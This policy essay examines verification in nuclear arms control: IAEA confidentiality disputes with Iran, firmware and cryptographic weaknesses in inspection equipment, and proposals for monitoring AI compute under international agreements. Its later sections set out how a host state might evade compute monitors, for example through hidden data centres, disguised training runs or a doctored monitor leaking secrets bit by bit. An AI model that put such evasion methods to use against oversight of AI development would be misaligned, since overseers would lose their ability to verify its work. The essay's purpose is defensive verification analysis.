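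If a government did leak its own intelligence, the agency could hardly have stopped it, but the leak still harmed the agency. Russia was already complaining that safeguards had become "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador used the affair to argue that the United States wanted a way into other countries' national security. Hibbs warned that governments will cooperate only if they trust the agency to handle such information properly.

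Iran has accused Grossi himself of disclosing secrets. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, he told interviewers that the country's most highly enriched uranium was still there, some of it under rubble. Iran's mission in Vienna protested that this was an unauthorised disclosure of protected information, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. Grossi gave no precise location in the quoted remarks, and inspectors had not seen the uranium since the strikes. But the safeguards agreement forbids the agency, with narrow exceptions, to communicate "any information" it obtains through safeguards, so Iran has an argument even when the information is vague.

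### Did the IAEA pass secrets to Israel?

Iran's most serious accusation is that the agency gave Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. In early June 2025 Iran announced that it had seized a large collection of documents about Israel's nuclear programme. Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reported that Iran had offered no evidence for this claim. Grossi said on 9 June that the information seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects, and that he had received no official communication about it.

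An Iranian outlet published the first documents on 12 June, the day the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations and the day before Israel attacked. They appeared to be correspondence involving Israel's ambassador to the agency, including a request to meet Grossi. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in them that Grossi had cooperated with Israel.

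The Cradle's *IAEA an 'instrument for Israel,' secret documents seized by Iran reveal* went much further, repeating the accusation that Iran's letters had reached Israeli intelligence through "covert conduits" and that several scientists had been assassinated because the agency disclosed their names. None of these reports includes a reply from the IAEA to that specific accusation, and Grossi's comments about Soreq came before the documents were published.

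The published correspondence is poor evidence for such a serious charge. Ambassadors to the agency routinely ask to meet its head, so a request for a meeting does not show that he handed over another country's letters. Israel also had other sources. In 2018 it announced that it had taken half a ton of documents about Iran's nuclear programme out of Iran. The UN Security Council had publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leader of Iran's early weapons programme, in a sanctions list in 2007, 13 years before his assassination.

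None of this rules out that someone at the agency passed a name to Israel. Israel certainly gives the agency information, and part of Iran's June 2025 complaint was that the agency had based its findings on Israeli material. This makes the suspicion easier to understand, but receiving intelligence from Israel is different from giving Iran's secrets to Israel.

Iran returned to the subject on 8 September 2026, the day before the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna said that breaches of confidentiality had disclosed sensitive information that others then "exploited to facilitate acts of sabotage against safeguarded nuclear facilities". The statement did not identify a leaked document, who leaked it or the sabotage it had made possible. The fear is reasonable because the agency holds information that could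 help a saboteur, but Iran has yet to connect a particular leak to a particular attack.

### What secure equipment can protect

Secure equipment could not have prevented most of these leaks. An IAEA camera can encrypt the pictures it sends to Vienna, but someone there has to decrypt them and write a report on what they show. The camera's seals and keys don't protect that report or a host's letters about its future plans.

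Equipment protects a secret best by keeping it from the inspector. If an information barrier shows only a green light, the inspector's notes can reveal only that result. This works for a measurement with an answer agreed in advance, but not for a building's floor plan or a list of questions, which inspectors need to read to do their jobs.

Other remedies therefore have to deal with people and paperwork. The agency has adopted some of them, and Iran has pressed for stricter limits on what reports contain. Each has a cost for public accountability:

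| Remedy | What it would not stop | Cost to public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Leaks of whatever the agency still collects | Less evidence for checking the agency's conclusions later |
| Keep sensitive data on site | Pages taken away by mistake, or notes made from them | The host can cut off the evidence by expelling inspectors |
| Log who opens each file | A reader with permission who describes it to someone else | Staff who want to expose wrongdoing are easier to trace |
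| Punish staff who leak | Leaks by diplomats, who answer to their own governments | Staff may avoid even legitimate discussion |
| Put less detail in reports | Theft of the underlying files | Outsiders cannot judge how strong the findings are |

Keeping data on site protects the host best, and some designs for monitoring AI computing rely on it. But an agency cannot consult the data after leaving the country. Inspectors likewise could not consult the sealed camera recordings kept in Iran after 2021.

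An access log is most useful for a file with few readers. If three people opened the list of planned questions, the agency would know where to start an investigation, but the log would be little help with a report that hundreds of officials in dozens of countries received. The agency could give each government a copy with slightly different wording, but a careful journalist would paraphrase the report rather than quote it. Even if the agency identified the source, it would have to accuse a member state that may sit on its board.

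The sharpest disagreement is over how much detail reports should include. In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for reports that included the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. In a report released in June 2026, the IAEA could not say where the uranium was, but it named 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not affected. An Iranian official might see this as a list of remaining targets, though Iran's attackers could probably have worked out most of the list from satellite images and earlier public reports.

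The same report also shows why detail is useful. In a footnote, the agency stated that it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms in its estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, so readers could see that the estimate rested almost entirely on checked material. If the agency had reported only that it was concerned about Iran's uranium, readers would have had to trust its judgment, and governments without large intelligence services would have had little other information to rely on.

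One compromise would be to publish the totals and put the locations in a restricted annex. But some people would still have to read the annex, and if it went to the whole board, those readers would include the same governments that already receive the reports that leak.

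## Can slow equipment approval keep up with AI-assisted attackers?

Equipment protects secrets only while its own defences work, and those defences become outdated. The IAEA began planning its current surveillance camera in 2003 and had almost finished installing it by mid-2025. By then the basic design was many years old, and AI systems were about to become much better at attacking software.

### From first plans to first use

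| | CargoScan | AVNG | IAEA's current camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | INF Treaty signed, December 1987 | Trilateral Initiative launched, September 1996 | Project begun, 2003 |
| On paper | Rules for its use signed, December 1989 | Joint US, Russian and IAEA description, autumn 2001 | Detailed design finished, March 2007 |
| Hardware | X-ray source installed, January 1990 | Progress report with photographs, 2005 | Prototypes accepted, September 2008 |
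| First use | Scans of departing railcars, by the end of March 1990 | Demonstration, June 2009 | Routine use, from 2012 |
| Time from start | 2 years 4 months | Almost 13 years | About 9 years |

Testing caused little of CargoScan's delay. The two governments took two years to sign the detailed rules, while Soviet engineers were still finishing the buildings. Once the X-ray source was in place, the scanner was working within about three months, despite the standoff over the railcar. The CargoScan dates come from the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) and the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

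The AVNG took the longest and achieved the least, since thirteen years of work ended in a demonstration rather than an inspection. The thirteen-year figure is a little unfair, because the experts spent the early years deciding what to measure. But the demonstration still came more than seven years after Langner and colleagues described the machine in 2001. *Progress of the AVNG System* (2005) appeared about halfway through that period.

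The camera is the best guide to routine approval, because no treaty dispute held it up. Queirolo and Stein (2009), in *The Next Generation Surveillance System*, and Haddal, DeLand and colleagues (2017), in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, describe the main steps for IAEA equipment:

1. The agency writes the requirements. For the camera it consulted inspectors and technicians, held a workshop with outside experts and published the result for comment. It awarded the contract in late 2004.
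2. Engineers design the device and build prototypes, with a review after each phase.
3. An independent team looks for vulnerabilities. If one member state's support programme developed the device, another state's programme does the review.
4. Technicians test the device in harsh conditions and under radiation, then try it in working plants, where operators can raise concerns.
5. The agency authorises the device for inspections, which can take several years.
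6. Unattended equipment runs in Vienna for 90 days, to match the usual time between inspectors' visits.
7. The agency installs the device, in some places only when a reactor shuts down.

The host may also want to examine the equipment, as Iran did before it accepted new cameras at Karaj. This takes longer when the design is unfamiliar: a few hours for a New START detector of a model Russia had already accepted, but up to 18 months for the Trilateral Initiative's new machine.

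Some of the camera's delay came from ordinary setbacks rather than caution. In early 2009 part of the work was six months late because the contractor had lost key staff, the software had caused unexpected problems, and the IAEA had been slow to specify how the camera should encrypt its data. Other time went into a useful redesign midway through the project, when the engineers replaced a separate analogue camera and its cable with a digital sensor on the main circuit board so that one tamper-indicating module could hold everything critical to security.

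Queirolo and Stein expected final acceptance in July 2010. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) put the start of routine use in 2012, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, from its annual report for 2012, says the agency completed the project that year. The agency also established a security policy for developing instruments that year, after engineers had designed the camera.

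Installing the new cameras took longer than developing them. In *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, Hadfi (2014) expected the agency to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four to five years, but the work took more than ten. The developers planned for the new model to stay in the field for fifteen to twenty years. If a camera installed in 2025 lasts fifteen years, inspectors will still be using a 2007 design in 2040. Haddal and colleagues warn that equipment designed today may lack the security it will need in five to ten years.

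### A fix that cancels the approval

Firmware is the software stored inside a device that makes its hardware work. If someone finds a flaw in a camera's firmware and corrects it, the camera no longer runs the version both sides approved. Even a one-character correction changes the hash that inspectors use to confirm that a device such as TRIS contains the agreed software.

Haddal and colleagues recommend another vulnerability review after every modification, before anyone uses the device. The inspector then has to authenticate the corrected device, and the host has to certify it. After the hidden antennas reported in UNSCOM's relay stations, a host has good reason to suspect an update. Leaving the firmware unchanged keeps the approval valid but also leaves the flaw in place.

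Examining the fix can also show the host where the flaw is, because the host can compare the old firmware with the new. Hackers use the same method to attack computers whose owners have not yet updated them. In arms control, the host is the suspected cheat, and it has both a right to study the fix and the unrepaired device in its building. The longer the examination takes, the more time the host has to exploit the flaw.

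The IAEA has also had difficulty maintaining its software for more ordinary reasons. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015) summarises a workshop that the agency held on the subject with the US government in May 2014. The participants found that the agency lacked an inventory of its instrument software, so it could not easily tell which devices contained a flawed piece of code. Laboratories and companies owned much of the code and often kept the source closed. Some programs depended on a single developer, and if that person left or died, there might be nobody who understood them.

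Even a small correction could require a formal project with a member state. The IAEA wanted to make minor changes itself, but it would then have had to track its own versions of each program. According to Hadfi, the new camera eases part of this problem by reporting which components it contains. Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues report in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that inspectors have used one program for reviewing images for more than two decades and that it has become increasingly hard to maintain.

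### More flaws, and better tools for using them

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. This distinction matters for a device that stays in service for years, because a known flaw that inspectors consider too hard to exploit may soon become exploitable.

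Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

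The average is also of little use for judging the security of a camera that a government has chosen to attack. Most criminals can move on to an easier target, but a host government that wants to hide a missing container has to defeat the equipment monitoring it. Haddal and colleagues add that the market for safeguards equipment is so small that a supplier can often guess who will use the equipment.

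Repairs are falling behind discoveries even in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had not yet fixed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to them, so about 4 percent had a fix. Some of the reports may have been recent. But most of these maintainers can release a fix without a rival government examining it first, while fixes to verification equipment may need that review.

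It is unclear how far these figures apply to the firmware of a sealed camera. A single-purpose camera has less code to attack than a web browser, and an attacker may have to extract the firmware from a chip before studying it. A host could extract it from a sample it had received for examination. AI would probably help the host read the code, but to make a hidden change to the hardware, someone would still have to make an altered chip and get it into the device.

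Keeping safeguards equipment off networks is a limited defence, because it stops most hackers from reaching a device but not the host, who can walk up to it. Haddal and colleagues note that equipment is usually at relatively low risk while in use because its owner controls access, but safeguards equipment is used in somebody else's building.

Mayhew thinks any modern version of the AVNG would probably have to stay off the internet. If someone attacked it anyway, investigators would struggle to establish who was responsible, and any accusation would quickly become political. The attack might also cast doubt on all the material that inspectors had already verified with the device.

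A hypothetical example shows why the speed of repairs matters. Suppose people find serious flaws in a camera at random, at an average rate of r per year, and each fix takes T years to reach the cameras. The chance that at least one known flaw is unfixed on any given day is 1 − e^(−rT).

| Serious flaws found | Time to approve and install a fix | Chance that a known flaw is open |
|---|---|---|
| One every three years | One year | 28 percent |
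| Two a year | One year | 86 percent |
| Two a year | One month | 15 percent |

In the middle row, a new flaw usually appears before the inspectors finish dealing with the last one. Faster approval more than makes up for the extra discoveries, but only if it is still thorough enough to catch a bad fix. The example also assumes that new flaws keep appearing at the same rate. A small program may have few flaws, so AI could find them all early.

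### Which keys does the equipment use?

Firmware can also become insecure without containing a mistake, because the keys that protect its data get easier to break. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a much larger one. The public record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. Eric Lu broke it with an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026).

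Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The mathematics was not new, but the agents did skilled programming work that had previously limited how many people could attempt such a calculation. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of these processors could now break a 1,024-bit key.

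It would be easy to conclude that the IAEA's signatures are now in danger, but the equipment uses several kinds of key:

| Equipment | Signing | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA camera, 2012 | DSA | AES with 128-bit keys, plus RSA certificates |
| Sandia monitor, first generation | Shared secret key | Shared secret key |
| Sandia monitor, second and third generations | Public-key signature | Shared secret key |
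| Sandia monitor, fourth generation | Public-key signature | Shared secret key created through a temporary public-key exchange |

Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes the camera, which signs its pictures with a public-key system called DSA. The label "DSA2K" presumably means 2,048-bit keys. DSA relies on a different mathematical problem from factoring, but the best attacks on the two problems are similar and take roughly as much work for keys of the same length.

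Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key gives about 74 bits of security, which means that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every possible value of a 74-bit secret key. The standard formula gives about 75 bits for an 896-bit key, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Each extra bit of security doubles the work, so a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to break than the new record, while a 2,048-bit key is more than 30 billion times harder. The records are no threat to the camera's signatures, provided that "2K" means 2,048 bits.

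The RSA certificates are harder to judge because Sandia does not give their length. The camera can hold up to four for encrypting its picture channels, and others for communication. If any are only 1,024 bits long, the IAEA should replace them.

Weak signing keys are mainly a risk to the inspector, because a host that could forge signatures could submit false pictures, though only until the IAEA stopped accepting the old key. When the encryption is weak, the host bears most of the risk, and replacing the key does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. Someone who recorded a camera's encrypted traffic years ago could read it once the key became breakable, and the pictures might still show the layout of a working plant.

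Sandia's monitors, which watch seals on containers, show how designers have dealt with both risks. Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe four generations in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (2014). In the first, staff loaded secret keys into each monitor by hand and entered copies in the inspector's computer, where a thief might find them. New records in factoring large numbers do not affect such keys. Secret keys also let designers use simpler electronics, which need less battery power and are easier to check for hidden features.

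The second generation made its own signing key, so the private half never left the device. But the monitor sent the public half to the inspector over a network the host controlled. If the host had also obtained the encryption key, it could have substituted its own public key, altered the messages and signed them again, all without factoring. The third generation prevented this substitution by having a device under the inspector's control sign each monitor's public key before installation.

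The fourth generation creates fresh encryption keys and discards the temporary keys used to exchange them, so someone who later steals the monitor's permanent key cannot use it to read recorded messages. The two ends can also renew the encryption key at any time without a visit.

Cryptographic methods can become outdated, as keys can. In 2012 the camera could protect its communications with any of six combinations of methods, three of which used the hash function SHA-1. In 2017 Haddal and colleagues advised against using SHA-1 to check software, because researchers had found a way to make two different files with the same hash. That attack does not break the camera's communications, which use SHA-1 in another way, but an engineer choosing methods today would leave out SHA-1.

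A large quantum computer would be a much greater threat, because it could break both RSA and DSA at the key lengths in use. In *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards*, Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues (2021) examined the IAEA's published data security requirements with this threat in mind. They made recommendations for past, current and future data, since an attacker may already have recorded some of the past data.

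### What the defenders gain

AI can also help the people approving the equipment. They have the source code and drawings, while an attacker may have only the finished device. A months-long approval process also gives them time to run a long automated search for flaws. Repeating the search with each new AI model would show whether an old design had become easier to attack. The host could run its own search during certification, but it might not disclose any flaws it found.

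For a small enough program, the two sides could go further and use formal proof. They would specify exactly what the program should do, then have a computer check a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. The program in IBX II, the warhead detector built around an old Apple computer, looks short enough for this. A full operating system would be far harder. The proof would cover only the properties the two sides had specified, and it would assume that the chip runs the code correctly. It also would not show that a particular device contained the proven program.

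Progress has been slower on checking the device itself. *Future Directions for Arms Control Verification Technologies* (Seager 2012), a Sandia presentation given in Moscow, listed tools for authenticating warhead-verification equipment among the needs of the next four to eight years. Twelve years later, Vavrek and colleagues still considered authentication unsolved. AI makes it easier to search code for flaws, but somebody still has to examine the hardware.

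### Approving the next repair in advance

The simplest way to shorten a repair is to make the replaceable part small. The IAEA's camera keeps its keys and everything else sensitive in a sealed core, so other people can replace the surrounding parts without access to the keys. If the flaw is in the core, inspectors can install a new core and take the old one home. They would avoid sending an update over the host's network and could examine the old core for signs that somebody had exploited the flaw.

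Software can have a similar structure. Participants in the 2014 workshop suggested separating the analysis from the display, security and communications, partly so that the IAEA could correct one component without seeing a company's secret formulas. This would also give both sides less to examine after a fix, though they would still have to check that the corrected part could not affect the others in new ways.

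An agreement could set out the update procedure in advance. Each side might have 30 days to examine a minor fix, for example, and both would have to sign it before the device accepted it. Each could build the firmware from the same source code and check that the results were identical. Haddal and colleagues advise getting a program's hash through a different channel from the program itself, so that an attacker would have to interfere with both channels.

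But a device that accepts updates also gives attackers a way in. The AVNG's designers avoided this by putting its programs on chips that nobody could rewrite. To correct a program, the two sides would have to open the machine and swap the chip together. That is slow, but both sides would see it happen. This method is better suited to a machine that measures warheads than to a thousand cameras in dozens of countries.

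A spare design would let inspections continue during the repair. If the two sides had already approved a second detector with different electronics and software, inspectors could switch to it as soon as they learned of a flaw in the first. The spare would roughly double the cost of approval, and it would help only if it did not contain the same flawed component.

Expiry dates would force both sides to plan replacements before the equipment became obsolete. In 2011 the IAEA was still replacing VACOSS, its first electronic seal, which dated from the late 1970s and which the manufacturer no longer supported. But a host that wanted less monitoring could delay the replacement and wait for the old equipment's approval to run out. The INF memorandum avoided a similar gap in monitoring in Utah by letting Soviet inspectors keep looking inside vehicles until any scanner they installed was working.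 An agreement with expiry dates could likewise let inspectors use more intrusive checks until the host accepted the new equipment.

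## What would monitors of AI computing have to do?

As of early December 2026, none of the main international commitments on AI provided for equipment to monitor AI computing, so governments had not yet had to approve any. The commitments mostly cover testing models and reporting incidents.

In the Paris Call of 9 November, governments and companies promised to develop common ways of evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. It includes verification among the subjects that urgently need results, but contains nothing about counting chips or monitoring data centres. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits the word "verification" from the same passage. The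 United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and a French safety group complained that the declaration was too weak.

A September appeal by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission went slightly further. It asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign it either.

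The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated, unverifiable pauses in AI development would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November he urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

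In September, the United States and China also agreed directly with each other to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Equipment in a data centre would reveal little about who approved a missile strike, so monitoring compute would suit other rules better, such as limits on training new models.

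Domestic law offers little to build on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own computing, and had no independent technical way to check the figures.

### Four claims to check

The most detailed account of what monitors would do is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. The paper covers only large-scale computing, defined as work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. An agreement might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop training it while the risks are unmanageable. Whatever the rule, inspectors need to know which models, data and code the host used so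 that they can run the agreed tests on them.

The host starts by declaring where its large groups of chips are and what they have been doing. The inspectors then check four claims:

| Claim | How a host might cheat | Proposed checks |
|---|---|---|
| The host has described its declared work truthfully | It reports a harmless training run in place of the real one | Records signed by the chips, network taps, or repeating random parts of the work on trusted computers |
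| The declared work follows the rules | It declares a forbidden model and hopes nobody notices | Agreed tests of the model, data or code on protected chips |
| Declared sites do no other large-scale work | It runs a secret job on declared chips | Signed records, network taps, or power meters and other sensors |
| No large undeclared sites exist | It hides a data centre or diverts chips to one | Tracking chips from factory to destruction, chips that refuse unapproved work, satellite images and inspections |

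Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from one the IAEA uses. Nuclear inspectors likewise have to check the material a state declares and look for any it has elsewhere.

Testing declared models is the task with the clearest working example. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute used chips' built-in protections to run confidential safety tests. The partners were all willing, however, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could defeat the current protections.

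To look for secret work at a declared site, inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips did and subtract what the host has declared. Sensors could help by showing that the chips used more power than the declared jobs needed, or that those jobs ran suspiciously slowly.

The accuracy of the estimate matters most at the largest sites. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and the host declares jobs that account for all of it. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 5 percent, up to 450,000 chip-days could have gone to something else. That is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for 90 days, enough to count as a large-scale project. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 5 percent error could conceal the use of only 500 chips. Leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

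Software can also infer what kind of work the chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was disguising it, but that researchers have not systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Even without disguise, they could produce many false alarms. If a site runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are secret training, a program that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly will flag 19 secret jobs and 49 innocent ones, and an inspector would have to ask the host about all 68.

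Inspectors could look for undeclared sites by tracking chips. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to Ansari, so a registry could record chips as they leave the factory. Random checks would then work much as they do for finding altered chips in a batch. If a host has secretly moved 5,000 of its 500,000 registered chips, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. The host might show them a counterfeit, so the chips would need identities that are hard to copy. The registry would also miss chips from a secret factory and, unless inspectors could trace them later, chips that the host bought before the registry existed.

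Satellites can spot large buildings and the heat they give off, but a host could hide a data centre underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues point out that this creates other risks for the host. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, and their employees might reveal the project.

A host needs to defeat only one of the four checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent, a careful host will build the data centre. Spending more on the stronger check would then achieve almost nothing. A host might also do some secret work at declared sites and some at a hidden one, so that neither part alone exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit, which would make the parts easier to catch but require more precise measurements.

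### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could cover all four claims. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

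The human layers could start first because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. IAEA reports are likely to leak for the same reason, but here the large number of people would help the inspectors.

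A host can reduce the chance of exposure by telling fewer people. With only 20 people in on the secret, the chance falls to 18 percent, and it would be lower still if the host chose them for loyalty and watched them closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation may reduce the number of people needed to develop a model.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host's permission, but UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows the risk of mixing their work with inspections. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, partly because authorising an international body to spy would expose states to new risks. Governments could still share what they learned with inspectors, as they do with the IAEA, but the inspectors would have to judge whether the information was genuine.

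The equipment layers are less independent than they appear. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, and if they shared the same computers, one hidden flaw could defeat both layers. Using two different computer designs would reduce this risk, but the host would then have to certify both. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their conclusion that states could "eventually" become confident in such a system therefore depends on work that had not been done when they wrote in 2025.

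### How ready is the equipment?

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms that others had proposed. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one is only a concept. These are some of the ratings most relevant to a treaty:

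| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Keeping a registry of chips | Near-term |
| Checking a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term in software, requires R&D to resist strong tampering |
| Counting operations inside a chip | Requires R&D |
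| Proving how a host trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Starting a training run only after several governments approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

The location check is a cheap near-term measure. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, the check does not show what the chip is computing.

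Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. This is true of mechanisms that look inside the computing, but the ratings also include strong options that are available now, such as inspections and power monitoring. An agreement that only limited how many chips each country could have at known sites would therefore be much easier to verify than one with rules about what models those chips could train.

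Even the rating for inspections depends on how demanding the inspection is. Inspectors could walk through a data centre and count its racks today. But in another paper that Ansari cites, a team led by Miles Brundage considered audits with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring to detect deception, and judged them "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

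For mechanisms inside chips, Ansari uses an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough to impose such mechanisms until about 2036 on an optimistic view, or about 2032 on a pessimistic one, which would leave no time to spare even on the fastest schedule.

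These estimates may also be too short for equipment that rivals have to share. They cover developing and deploying the chips, but a rival government would also want time to examine the design. The IAEA's current camera, which is far simpler than an AI chip, took about nine years from the start of the project to routine use.

Harack and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which found that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. The two conclusions are compatible if the early rules rely on inspections and on equipment outside the chips, which doesn't require a new generation of processors, but they are much harder to reconcile if the agreement needs chips that count their own operations. Harack and colleagues' timetable also depends on governments starting the work before they have a treaty.

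Installing the equipment would also be a large job. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the American chip designer NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data centre processors in 2023. Replacing that many insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be cheaper, but fitting one to every chip would still take millions of devices, and the IAEA needed more than ten years to replace some 1,200 cameras. Using one sensor for each rack of servers would require far fewer, but would lead to larger errors in the accounts.

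### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The comparison with nuclear inspections is reasonable. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips come from few factories, have both peaceful and military uses, and are expensive to make. Large numbers of them also need buildings that are hard to conceal. Nuclear precedents also help with practical problems. For example, hosts have long escorted inspectors to stop them from spying, and data centre operators could do the same.

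Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper, was optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In a passage that Ansari quotes, he argues that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had successfully managed. The condition is important because inspectors had not managed to authenticate a device that measured a secret warhead. An AI agreement that depended on a similar device would require more than nuclear arms control has achieved.

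Ansari accepts the comparison but notes its limits. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders will not pick them up. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is advancing much faster.

A warhead check gives one answer about one object, using a test that the two sides agreed on in advance. AI inspectors would instead face a constant flow of new models, data and code, and the tests would have to change as developers found new risks. Baker and colleagues suggest that the same equipment could run whatever tests the rules require, so the two sides would not have to approve a new machine for every rule. But inspectors who could keep changing the test would learn a little more each time, as they would with an adjustable plutonium threshold.

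How much of a secret could leak depends on its size. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A monitor that gave one pass-or-fail answer a minute would release about 5 million bits in ten years, less than a millionth of the total. But a valuable training method might fit on a page of 2,000 characters, or about 16,000 bits. A doctored monitor that hid one bit in each answer could send out that page in 11 days. A host would therefore have to limit how often the monitor reported and approve each new test.

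The secrets would also belong to more people. A nuclear weapons laboratory answers to its government, whereas a commercial data centre may hold the work of several AI companies and their customers, some of them foreign. If inspectors found a violation, they would have to establish whether the customer, the data centre's owner or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report violations on their own premises or territory, so that failing to report one would count against them.

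Some critics doubt that inspectors could keep track of AI computing at all. Ansari attributes the strongest sceptical position to Mueller, a researcher who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Recent experiments lend this some support. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents, and one project's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Ansari warns that if such methods keep improving, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

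The objection is weaker for the largest models, because nobody yet knows whether scattered computers can keep up with the best data centres. Tracking chips would also help wherever they were, as long as training still needed thousands of specialised ones. But the critics are right that a limit based on computing power weakens over time. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the number of chips needed to train a given model falls steadily as algorithms and chips improve. If that number halved each year, a project that needed 8,000 chips would need only 1,000 three years later and could fall below the threshold for inspection.

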